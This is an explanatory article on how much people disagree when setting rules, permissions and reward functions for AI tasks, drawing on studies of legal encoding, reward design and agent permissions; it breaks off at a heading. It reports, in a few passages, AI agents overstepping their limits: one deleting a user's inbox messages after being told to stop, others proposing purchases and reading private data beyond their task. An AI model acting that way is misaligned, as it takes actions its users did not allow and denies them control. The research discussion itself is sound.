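# How much people disagree when they specify constraints for the same AI task

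## What does it mean to disagree about the same task, and how is it measured?

When an AI system does a task for people, someone has to decide what it should achieve, what it must never do and when it has to stop and ask. When several people decide these things for the same system and task, their answers differ. Researchers have measured the differences in program code, permissions, scoring criteria and judgements of finished outputs. An operator is the person or organisation that sets the rules for a system. A specification is whatever a person supplies to say what the system should do, and a constraint is the part that says what it must not do, or may do only on some condition. Much of the evidence comes from annotators, who are recruited by researchers or companies to judge AI outputs and usually have no responsibility for the system in use.

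Suppose the two partners who run a small office use an AI assistant to manage an inbox and make purchases. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools to send messages and place orders as well as write text. Either partner could constrain it in at least five ways.

| Form | What a partner might supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | "Don't delete anything important." | Which messages are important |
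| Permission | Spending: ask. Deleting: never. | What the partner will answer when the assistant asks |
| Reward function | +1 for each message answered, −20 for each message wrongly deleted | Anything without a score |
| Rubric | Reply is accurate (0 to 4); reply reveals nothing private (yes or no) | What separates a 2 from a 3 |
| Ranking | Draft B is better than draft A. | Why B is better |

A rule in words is easy to write, but the system may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Permissions avoid this weakness if separate software checks each action and can block it. In Yan's experiment, people without professional software backgrounds chose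 "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

A reward function gives a numerical score to situations or actions, and a learning system then tries to maximise the total, so whoever writes the function has to decide how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. The −20 in the table implies that twenty answered messages make up for one lost one, a trade-off that few people who write "don't delete anything important" will have considered. Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for scoring a response, raise a different difficulty. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, warn that raters may read a broad criterion such as "quality" inconsistently. They distinguish holistic rubrics,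 which ask for one overall judgement, from analytic ones, which score each criterion separately. They worked with two published sets of rubrics for the same student essays, one of which scores writing conventions while the other tells raters to disregard them.

The form of the question also affects the answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgements, and that finer scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels. The two partners might therefore agree about which draft is better and still give it different scores.

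### How choices become a reward model

Rankings need a further step before they can steer a system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare behaviour because a hand-written reward function often misses what its author wants. For example, the reward function for a table-cleaning robot must be written in terms of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone.

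Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A neural network learned to score the preferred clips higher, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of choice. A network that learns a reward function from people's choices in this way is called a reward model. Meanwhile, the agent practised the task and adjusted its behaviour to collect more of the predicted reward, and the contractors judged new clips of that behaviour. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

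Developers later applied the same idea to language models, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers train the language model further to get higher scores. This procedure is now one part of a longer sequence called post-training.

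The database that Christiano and colleagues describe recorded each pair of clips and the choice between them, but not who made it. The network would therefore learn the same difference in scores, one that predicts clip A with a probability of 0.7, whether seven contractors in ten prefer A or a single contractor chooses it seven times in ten.

### Text, behaviour and goals

Two specifications can be compared by their text, the behaviour that follows from them or the goals of the people who wrote them. They often match in one of these respects but differ in another.

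Two people can specify a task differently and still get the same behaviour. Suppose one scores a polite reply 1 and a curt reply 0, while the other scores them 101 and 100. The gap is the same, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length theory of deep learning, notes that different reward functions can induce exactly the same preference probabilities. Rules in words can coincide too. "Ask before every purchase" and "ask before any purchase over $50" produce identical behaviour in a month when everything costs more than $50 but differ on the first $12 order, so identical behaviour shows agreement only on the cases that somebody has tried.

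Conversely, people can apply the same rule differently. In Yan's experiment, 23 participants had set the rule for private information to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent requested permission. During a simulated day, the agent asked to read private messages, which its assigned task did not require. All 23 saw the same description of the action, but 17 approved it and 6 refused.

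Software can also introduce differences. A rule such as "never delete" has no effect until something determines which tools delete things, and Yan built a language-model classifier to do this. (The participants' simulated day did not rely on it, because a researcher had checked and fixed the category of every action beforehand.) When the classifier labelled ten deliberately difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. In a simulation on 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. An operator who saw only the resulting behaviour might mistake these failures for the effects of a colleague's laxer rule.

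Goals are harder to compare because nobody observes them directly. Both partners may forbid the assistant to read staff messages, one to respect privacy and the other to avoid a lawsuit. Their rules and the assistant's behaviour will match at first, but if a lawyer advises that reading the messages carries no legal risk, the second partner may no longer want the rule. People with the same goal may also write different rules. Of two people who fear losing mail, one may ban deletion while the other permits it after thirty days in an archive.

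Yan also distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted the agent to take it without asking. If a user requests an airport ride, booking it is plainly part of the task, but the user may still want to approve the payment. Two users can differ on whether they want to approve it and still agree on what the task is.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Most measurements compare the answers that people give for a fixed list of cases. For example, two operators might each judge the same 100 actions that the inbox assistant could take.

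| | Second operator allows | Second operator forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator allows | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First operator forbids | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 85 + 5 = 90 actions, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But each of them allows 90% of the actions, so they would often agree even if they both answered at random at that rate. They would both allow an action with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both forbid it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82.

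Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the two people actually fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to kappa for medical researchers, likewise considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. The two operators' kappa is below 0.60 even though they agree nine times in ten.

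Part of the reason is the lopsided mix of answers. Two other operators who also matched on 90 actions, but who each forbade half the list, would have a chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.80. McHugh cites a laboratory comparison of human and automated detection with 94.2% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.555. Safety labels are often skewed too, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. McHugh also makes the more basic objection that kappa's correction assumes raters guess, independently of each other and at their usual rates, when trained raters seldom guess.

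That objection is a strong one for operators, who presumably do not guess about their own rules. Still, the low kappa in the example reflects real disagreement, since both operators forbid only five of the 15 actions that at least one of them forbids. Those 15 actions are the ones that matter to anyone interested in constraints, but the 85 harmless actions on which everybody agrees largely hide the disagreement over them. Fixed thresholds help little here. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, that such thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores depend on the task and the data.

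Cohen's kappa handles two people. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It also allows for degrees of disagreement, which suits permissions because a study can count "allow" against "never" as a wider gap than "allow" against "ask". James describes alpha as equivalent to kappa for two annotators with complete data. This is approximately true in the example above, where alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444, but alpha calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers, so the two can differ more when one person is much stricter than the other. Three annotators in Yan's project reached a high alpha of 0.88 when they labelled what 120 software tools can do, but they weren't asked what an agent should be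 free to do with those tools.

### From a split to pairwise agreement

Studies of preferences often report how frequently two people choose the same output. That figure is lower than many readers would expect from the size of the majority. Let a share p of a large population prefer A to B, and draw two people at random. Both prefer A with probability p × p, and both prefer B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so they agree with probability

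p² + (1 − p)²

| Share preferring A | Probability that two people agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

If 70% of people choose answer A and 30% choose answer B, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. A system that always gives answer A satisfies 70% of people, and no single answer does better. The share of users a shared system disappoints can therefore be lower than the pairwise disagreement rate, here 30% rather than 42%.

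The two people drawn must be different people, which lowers the figure slightly in a small group. The 23 participants who had all written "ask" split 17 to 6 over the private messages, so the chance that two of them let the agent do the same thing is (17 × 16 + 6 × 5) / (23 × 22), or 0.60. Comparing only what they wrote would give 1.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using it on an average across questions can overstate the typical majority. If half the questions in a study produce unanimity and the other half an even split, average pairwise agreement is 0.75. The formula would then give a typical majority of 85%, but the best single answer to each question would satisfy only 75% of people on average.

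### The same person, asked twice

A 70–30 split between A and B can come from two different kinds of population. In one, 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. In the other, everyone is alike, and each person picks A 70% of the time, depending on mood or attention. Two people agree 58% of the time in either case, so the only way to tell the populations apart is to ask the same people again. Everyone in the first population repeats their earlier answer, while people in the second repeat it just 58% of the time, which is also how often they agree with someone else.

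Within-person consistency, the rate at which people repeat their own answers, is therefore the baseline for any figure about disagreement between people. Even small lapses lower it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, which means a wrong choice about 5% of the time when one clip is far better than the other. Two contractors who wanted the same thing would then agree on about 90% of such pairs (0.95² + 0.05²). The two operators also agreed on 90% of their 100 actions. If each of them reversed ten of their own decisions when asked again a few weeks later, their ten disagreements would be no evidence that they want different things.

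Real annotators sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) showed annotators the same images again after five months and concluded that some of the variation between two people would occur even if they were exactly alike. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that annotators changed about a quarter of their answers after two weeks. They propose considering agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency over time. Low agreement between people who are each consistent suggests differing perspectives, whereas low agreement combined with low consistency suggests an ambiguous question or careless work. Their small experiment did not confirm that this scheme separates subjective items from ambiguous ones, so it is better treated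 as a guide to interpretation than as a test.

Disagreement implies error only if the question has one right answer. McHugh reads 80% agreement as 20% faulty data, because only one of two conflicting raters can be correct. That reasoning suits laboratory samples, but it poorly suits the question of whether an assistant may read somebody's private messages, where each operator may be correctly reporting a different wish. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical model that handles both situations. It separates an item's difficulty, a person's stable tendencies and momentary noise, and it allows the true answer to be the same for everyone or different for each person.

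Consistency alone does not show whether someone holds a different view or keeps making the same mistake. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who, lacking medical knowledge, twice marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false. An operator who believes that "delete" only moves a message to the bin would be just as consistent, and would look the same in the data as someone who is less concerned about deletion.

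## How different are the rules and reward functions that specialists write?

Three research teams have given trained people the same law or task and had each of them formalise it. The participants were computer science students, legal research assistants and practitioners of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. None of them was an operator responsible for a deployed system.

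### Speed limits as code

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were third-year students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The law was New York State's, according to Sousa e Silva's 2016 review of *Robot Law*. Each student received speed readings from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and realistic speed limits for the route. They had two weeks to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets.

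For a single commute of about an hour, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. The students did not collaborate, and none had legal training.

Two choices are enough to produce a range like that: how much speeding to tolerate, and whether consecutive readings above the limit count as one offence or several. For example, a car on a road with a 55 mph limit might produce the readings 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 56, 61, 63, 58 and 55.

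| What the program does | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Issues a ticket for each reading above 55 | 7 |
| Issues a ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
| Does the same, but tolerates 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| Does the same, but tolerates 10 mph over the limit | 0 |

All four programs enforce a 55 mph limit. A police officer with a speed gun seldom has to choose between them, because the gun measures speed at one moment, not continuously, and most officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit anyway. Such tolerance is practical, since the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to exactly 55 mph. An AI assistant's instructions can have similar gaps. An order for three items could count as one purchase or three under the instruction "ask before every purchase".

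Part of the spread arose because the researchers gave the programmers different instructions. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They also prepared a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney checked, and explained it aloud to one group. The range from none to one per reading covers all 52 programmers, so people with identical instructions would probably differ less. But an operator who only asks a contractor to enforce the speed limit leaves the contractor to assume whether to follow its letter or its intent, and the researchers attributed the variation to assumptions of this kind.

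All but one of the student programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own code, and the exception wanted a back door for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programs are therefore poor evidence of what the students wanted from speed enforcement. Two students whose programs issued very different numbers of tickets may have largely agreed on how the police should treat someone driving at 57.

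### Copyright law as code

Lawyers might do better than programmers who have never studied law. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) recruited three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on turning Australian legislation into code. They encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. A coder first defines true-or-false statements, called atoms, such as "the work is a computer program", and then combines them into if–then rules.

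In week 1, the three worked separately on exceptions to copyright infringement for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In week 2, they encoded sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They first met for two hours to draft a common list of atoms, then wrote their rules alone.

To compare two coders, the researchers divided the number of atoms that appeared in both files by the average number of atoms per file, a measure called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If one coder defines 60 atoms and another 40, and 10 match, the similarity is 10 / 50, or 20%. The researchers did the same for rules and averaged the results over the three pairs of coders. They then compared the files again after cleaning them, which meant standardising capital letters and tenses, removing filler words such as "the", and repairing some rules that would not run.

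| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the jump in atoms between the two weeks follows from the study's design rather than the two hours of discussion, since the coders could consult the agreed list while they worked. The rules are more informative because each person wrote them independently. As written, they hardly became more alike. Only one pair of coders had any rule in common in week 2. Their files contained 43 and 24 rules, so their similarity of 3.03% amounts to about one shared rule.

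After cleaning, the rise is larger, from 16.85% to 38.72%, but its cause is uncertain. The two weeks covered different sections of the Act, and the week 2 sections may have been easier to encode similarly. Witt and colleagues say that the weeks are not directly comparable and that results from three people do not generalise to other coders.

Even if the coders agreed about the law, their rules would match less often than their atoms, because a rule matches only when all its parts do. If a rule contained five atoms and each had an 85% chance of matching a colleague's, the whole rule would match only 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

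Comparing the text of rules also counts some legally equivalent rules as different. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written in Turnip as one rule or as two, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The coders also chose different levels of detail. One wrote a single atom for "research or study", while another wrote eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. A rule linking the eight atoms to the single one would reconcile the two versions.

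A provision on commercial rental shows how easily such differences can become substantive. It gives the copyright owner an exclusive right over certain works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule that applies only if the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule granting the right, a separate exception for computer programs, and a statement that the exception takes priority. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound, and both give the same result when it is known whether the work is a computer program.

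The two versions can give different results when nobody has said whether the work is a computer program. In the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. Taken literally, the single rule grants nothing until somebody establishes that the work is not a computer program, while the general rule grants the right until somebody establishes that it is. The same difference would matter a great deal for an inbox assistant. A programmer could encode "delete messages that are not important" and "delete messages, except important ones" so that a message of unknown importance is kept under the first and deleted under the second, even though the two instructions sound equivalent.

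The text can also hide disagreement. Three coders who all write an atom for "fair dealing" will be scored as agreeing about it, even if they would judge the same photocopied chapter differently. Some facts remain indeterminate until a case arises, as Witt and colleagues acknowledge, so coders cannot settle them in advance by agreeing on terms.

### Comparing decisions instead of text

A better test of whether two encodings express the same law is to compare the outcomes they produce. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, did this for nine formalisations of ten provisions of EU law, written by language models instead of lawyers. For each pair, they matched the corresponding parts and then used a SAT solver to look for facts on which the two formalisations would give opposite answers. A SAT solver searches for combinations of true and false statements that satisfy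 a set of conditions. The researchers turned a selection of the results into concrete scenarios.

Structural similarity between two formalisations did not predict how much their decisions diverged. The 16.85% and 38.72% figures from the copyright experiment are therefore weak evidence of how often the three coders' rules would decide a real dispute differently. Some of the models' disagreements mirrored controversies in the legal commentary, so not all of them were mistakes. Others may have been artefacts of the method, because each model saw only the provision, although legal definitions and exceptions often appear elsewhere, and because the matching step relied on a language model that the researchers could not guarantee was correct.

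Two readings of a law can also agree on nearly every case. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise in a given year, and checked it against what listed companies had disclosed. The data covered 10,901 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). A 2014 provision let some growing companies keep their old status until March 2018, but its wording leaves unclear whether they then got three more years of grace. The two readings give different answers for only 189 firm-years, less than 2% of the data. As with the two operators who agreed on 90 of 100 actions, someone who looked only at the overall rate of agreement would miss a real dispute.

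Of those 189, the disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130. This is decent evidence about practice, but it does not settle what the law requires, because companies can misread a provision too. Rare disagreements can also have large effects. Bae cites work by Coppola in which competing readings of Italy's electoral law lead to different deputies being elected on the 2022 data.

Bae also had four language models write the rules. In an exploratory analysis, giving a model the right provisions helped less when Bae graded the output against the disclosures instead of Bae's own program. Part of that difference follows from how the comparison works, but it is still sensible to warn that a program can score well merely by sharing its grader's interpretation.

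### One goal, thirty reward functions

People can honestly disagree about what rule a statute sets. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) largely removed that source of disagreement by telling every participant what counted as success. They recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, from four US research universities and asked each to train an agent in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty.

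The world is a grid of squares with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it can become thirsty again with a probability of 0.1, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to the water.

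Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The table shows the reward function that follows directly from the goal, alongside those of two participants, P23 and P25.

| Agent's state | Stated goal | P23 | P25 |
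|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P23's reward function gives 0.5 at every step to an agent that never leaves the water, because that agent is always hungry and not thirsty. The numbers look sensible in that being fed and watered earns the most, being hungry and thirsty earns the least, and a drink, which the agent needs before it can eat, earns something in between. Whether the agent should ever leave to eat depends on the distance between food and water, which is 3 to 9 steps in the smaller grid that P23 used. The rough calculation below compares a successful round trip with staying at the water.

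| | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty (0.5 a step) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Eat for about 10 steps, until thirst returns (1.0 a step) | 10 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty (−0.05 a step) | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Total reward | 11.35 | 14.05 |
| Total steps | 16 | 28 |
| Reward per step | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Reward per step for staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |

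When the food is nearby, the agent clearly earns more reward by going to eat. When the food is 9 steps away, a successful trip earns only as much as staying at the water, and most trips fail because the agent has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of becoming thirsty before it arrives, compared with 27% at 3 steps. The agent therefore maximises P23's reward by standing at the water, hungry, for the whole episode, which scores zero under the stated goal.

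Booth and colleagues called a reward function valid for a layout if an agent maximising it would do as well on the stated goal as one maximising the goal directly. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants (83%) had written a valid function. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) had.

The researchers trace most of the invalid functions to participants choosing numbers by how good each state was. As they worked, 83% of participants described doing this, whereas only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. That ranking is coherent, but an agent that maximises the resulting total reward drinks forever. P23 observed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the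 agent would collect it at the water, yet P23's reward function, quoted above, includes one.

Some of the failures have more charitable explanations. Each time a participant trained an agent, the software placed the food and water at random, and only four of the 12 possible layouts put them in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, somebody who trained the required minimum of three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing one of these hard layouts. The bonus also went to the best-performing agents, which encouraged participants to add hints that might speed up learning. The hints were unnecessary, because every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain 0, 0, 1, 1, but 97% of participants added some.

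Whatever the cause, these people shared a goal and still specified different behaviour. The chance that two of the 30 participants, drawn at random, both wrote a function that was valid in the hardest layout is 21% (14/30 × 13/29). An observer who saw only the reward functions, or only the agents that maximised them, might conclude that some participants valued water over food. The chance that two agents behave alike is higher than 21%, because two invalid functions can both keep an agent at the water, so agreement in behaviour does not prove success.

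Two operators could use the same reward function and still get agents that behave very differently, because they chose different training algorithms. Booth and colleagues took one participant's reward function, a set of four numbers, and trained agents on it with two standard algorithms, DDQN and A2C. Over 5,000 practice episodes and 30 repetitions, the DDQN agents spent an average of about 139,000 steps without hunger and the A2C agents about 15,000.

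The researchers could identify errors only because they had a true score to check against. They note that such a score is difficult to write down for many real tasks. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an odd reward function reflects a mistake or a difference of opinion.

### People without technical training

People without AI expertise do not simply do much worse than these practitioners, according to *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025). The researchers showed participants a video of the behaviour they should specify, such as a robot moving a suitcase. Participants specified it both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward function, by giving points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. The researchers then ran two variations with other participants.

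| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original videos (15 people, three tasks each) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlight when facts change (5 people, three tasks each) | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, without actions (15 people, one task) | 67% | 67% |

In the original version, the most common mistake in the goals was to include something that was true during the video but not at the end. For example, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down before the video ends, which makes the goal impossible to achieve. Once the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%. The samples are tiny, but the rise suggests that many participants had understood the behaviour and misunderstood what they were supposed to enter on the form.

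These percentages are not comparable with the 47% and 83% in Hungry Thirsty, where chance events made the task harder and the reward had to work in every layout. The tasks here had no randomness and only a handful of facts, but correct answers still varied. Of the 45 reward functions in the original study, 21 were correct, but only one of those was as short as possible. Sixteen gave points for more than was necessary, and four permitted behaviour other than that in the video.

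People were much better at reading specifications than at writing them. Another 15 participants, shown a finished goal or reward function, picked the matching video from three options 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Picking from three is easier than writing a specification, but the gap suggests that people might write better rules if they could see the behavior their rules produce.

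In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), users drew traffic rules on the map of an industrial site for a robot that transports materials. They could mark one-way roads, reduced-speed zones and areas to avoid, and their maps varied widely. The software then showed each user pairs of routes, typically a slower one that obeyed more rules and a faster one that broke some. It used their choices to estimate how much delay they would accept to keep each rule. After at most 20 choices, nearly all users had accepted some violations, the robot's performance had improved by 14% on average, and the users' specifications had become more alike.

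The users may have wanted similar things all along and differed mainly in how well they foresaw the delays their rules would cause. In support of this, the users whose rules had slowed the robot most gained most from the process. But the method itself makes convergence more likely. It begins by treating every rule as absolute and then learns which ones the robot may break, so it tends to move everybody towards the same map with no rules on it. It also shows people the time a rule adds more readily than the accident it might prevent. A user who accepts a shortcut through a slow zone has expressed a preference about routes on a screen, and might want something different with pedestrians nearby.

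Users can also specify a task by performing it, in which case they leave even more unsaid. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance does not matter to them, or perhaps they were too busy with the cup to think about it. The researchers model the probability of a demonstration as proportional to

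exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ measures some feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about the feature and β is how reliably the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of β and θ affects the result. A person who cares a great deal but pays little attention (θ = 2, β = 0.1) will produce the same demonstrations as one who cares little and pays full attention (θ = 0.2, β = 1).

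More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish these two people, so the robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that make this clear. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after such an explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. However, a language model first judges which features are likely to matter, so the robot may never ask about a user's unusual concern.

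## How much do people differ over what an AI agent may do for them?

People can answer a permission request without writing code or doing arithmetic, so they avoid many of the mistakes people make when writing reward functions. They still differ widely in what they permit. The most direct evidence comes from Yan, who had 113 US residents supervise the same simulated day. None worked in the software industry, and they acted as users of an imaginary assistant rather than operators of a real one.

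### Seven actions that nobody requested

The assistant tidied an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. It proposed 18 scripted actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond the assigned task (overreach).

Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. Another 44 decided on only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, because a language model had already selected the others to run without approval. The remaining 35 first wrote four standing rules and then decided only on the actions those rules left open.

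The group that ruled on every action provides the cleanest measure of disagreement. The last column of the table below shows the pairwise agreement implied by each approval rate.

| Unrequested action | Approved it | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 79% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 54% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 54% |
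| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 54% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 54% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 56% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 67% |

Two people picked at random would agree about the bank transactions only slightly more than half the time. Across the seven actions, they would agree 60% of the time. The 44 participants who had the model's help were similarly divided. Half of them bought the insurance, and 43.2% let the assistant read the messages.

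The participants disagreed much less about the actions that the task required. Those who ruled on every action approved 94.1% of the required ones, which implies that two of them would agree on a required action at least 89% of the time. A rule such as "do only what the task requires" might therefore settle most disputes, but it would also block the call to the airport, which almost everyone was happy to allow.

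Each of the four actions in the 35.3% rows had approval from 12 of the 34 people, but the totals don't show whether it was the same 12 each time. If it was, a single strict-or-lenient setting per person would capture most of the disagreement; otherwise, everyone would need several rules.

These estimates are also imprecise because the sample had only 34 people. An approval rate of 35% in the sample is compatible with a rate of about 20% to 50% in a wider population, which would put pairwise agreement between 68% (at 20% approval) and 50% (at 50% approval).

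### What "ask" conceals

The 35 participants who wrote rules appear to have agreed far more. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For spending money, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", so two participants picked at random had about a 78% chance of having written the same rule. The only obvious split was over private data, where 23 chose "ask", 10 "never" and 2 "allow".

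People who agreed that the assistant should ask first still disagreed about what to approve. The 31 who wanted it to ask before spending split 19 to 12 over the lounge pass, so two of them chosen at random would agree 51% of the time. The 31 who had written "ask" for sending or publishing all approved the call to the airport but split 15 to 16 over the public post. If the two partners in the small office both write "ask before spending", what the assistant buys may depend on which of them answers.

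People also had different reasons for choosing "ask". Before the simulated day, each participant judged two examples in every category, saying whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. In 51 cases, a participant answered "ask" to both examples and then wrote "ask" as the rule. In another 53, the participant had answered the two examples differently. Someone might want the assistant to pay a small necessary fee by itself but never to buy an optional extra. Neither "allow" nor "never" suits that person, and "ask" was the only compromise available. Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount, might make it easier to decide in advance.

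Requiring the agent to ask first was a weak constraint. Participants with standing rules approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that the agent had to ask them about. Including the actions that ran automatically, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action and 46% among those who had the model's help.

Approval rates differ partly because people who wrote "never" received no requests to approve. But that cannot explain the difference in final outcomes. When automatic decisions are counted too, 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who decided on every action. The way a system asks for permission can evidently change people's answers, so two people's settings may differ because they used different interfaces.

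The comparison between groups is weakened because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later and did not assign them at random. The original random sample included only 16 rule-writers, but they also blocked an estimated 25 percentage points less overreach than those who ruled on every action.

### Whether people keep to what they said

Outcomes during the day matched the same person's earlier stated preference 75.2% of the time among people who decided on every action and 74.1% of the time among those who had the model's help. Writing rules did not improve the match.

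These figures don't measure how consistent each person was, because the earlier questions were more general. A participant who said the assistant should never buy "an optional add-on or pass" later had to decide about one particular lounge pass for $25. Still, the changes were large. Where rule-writers had chosen "ask" as their rule, they received 56 requests for kinds of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

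They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without much thought. Nobody answered the same request twice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement over bank transactions comes from stable differences between people. Participants also spent only about 11 minutes on it on average. No real money or messages were at risk, and people may well be more relaxed about an imaginary bank account than about their own.

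### Sharing personal data

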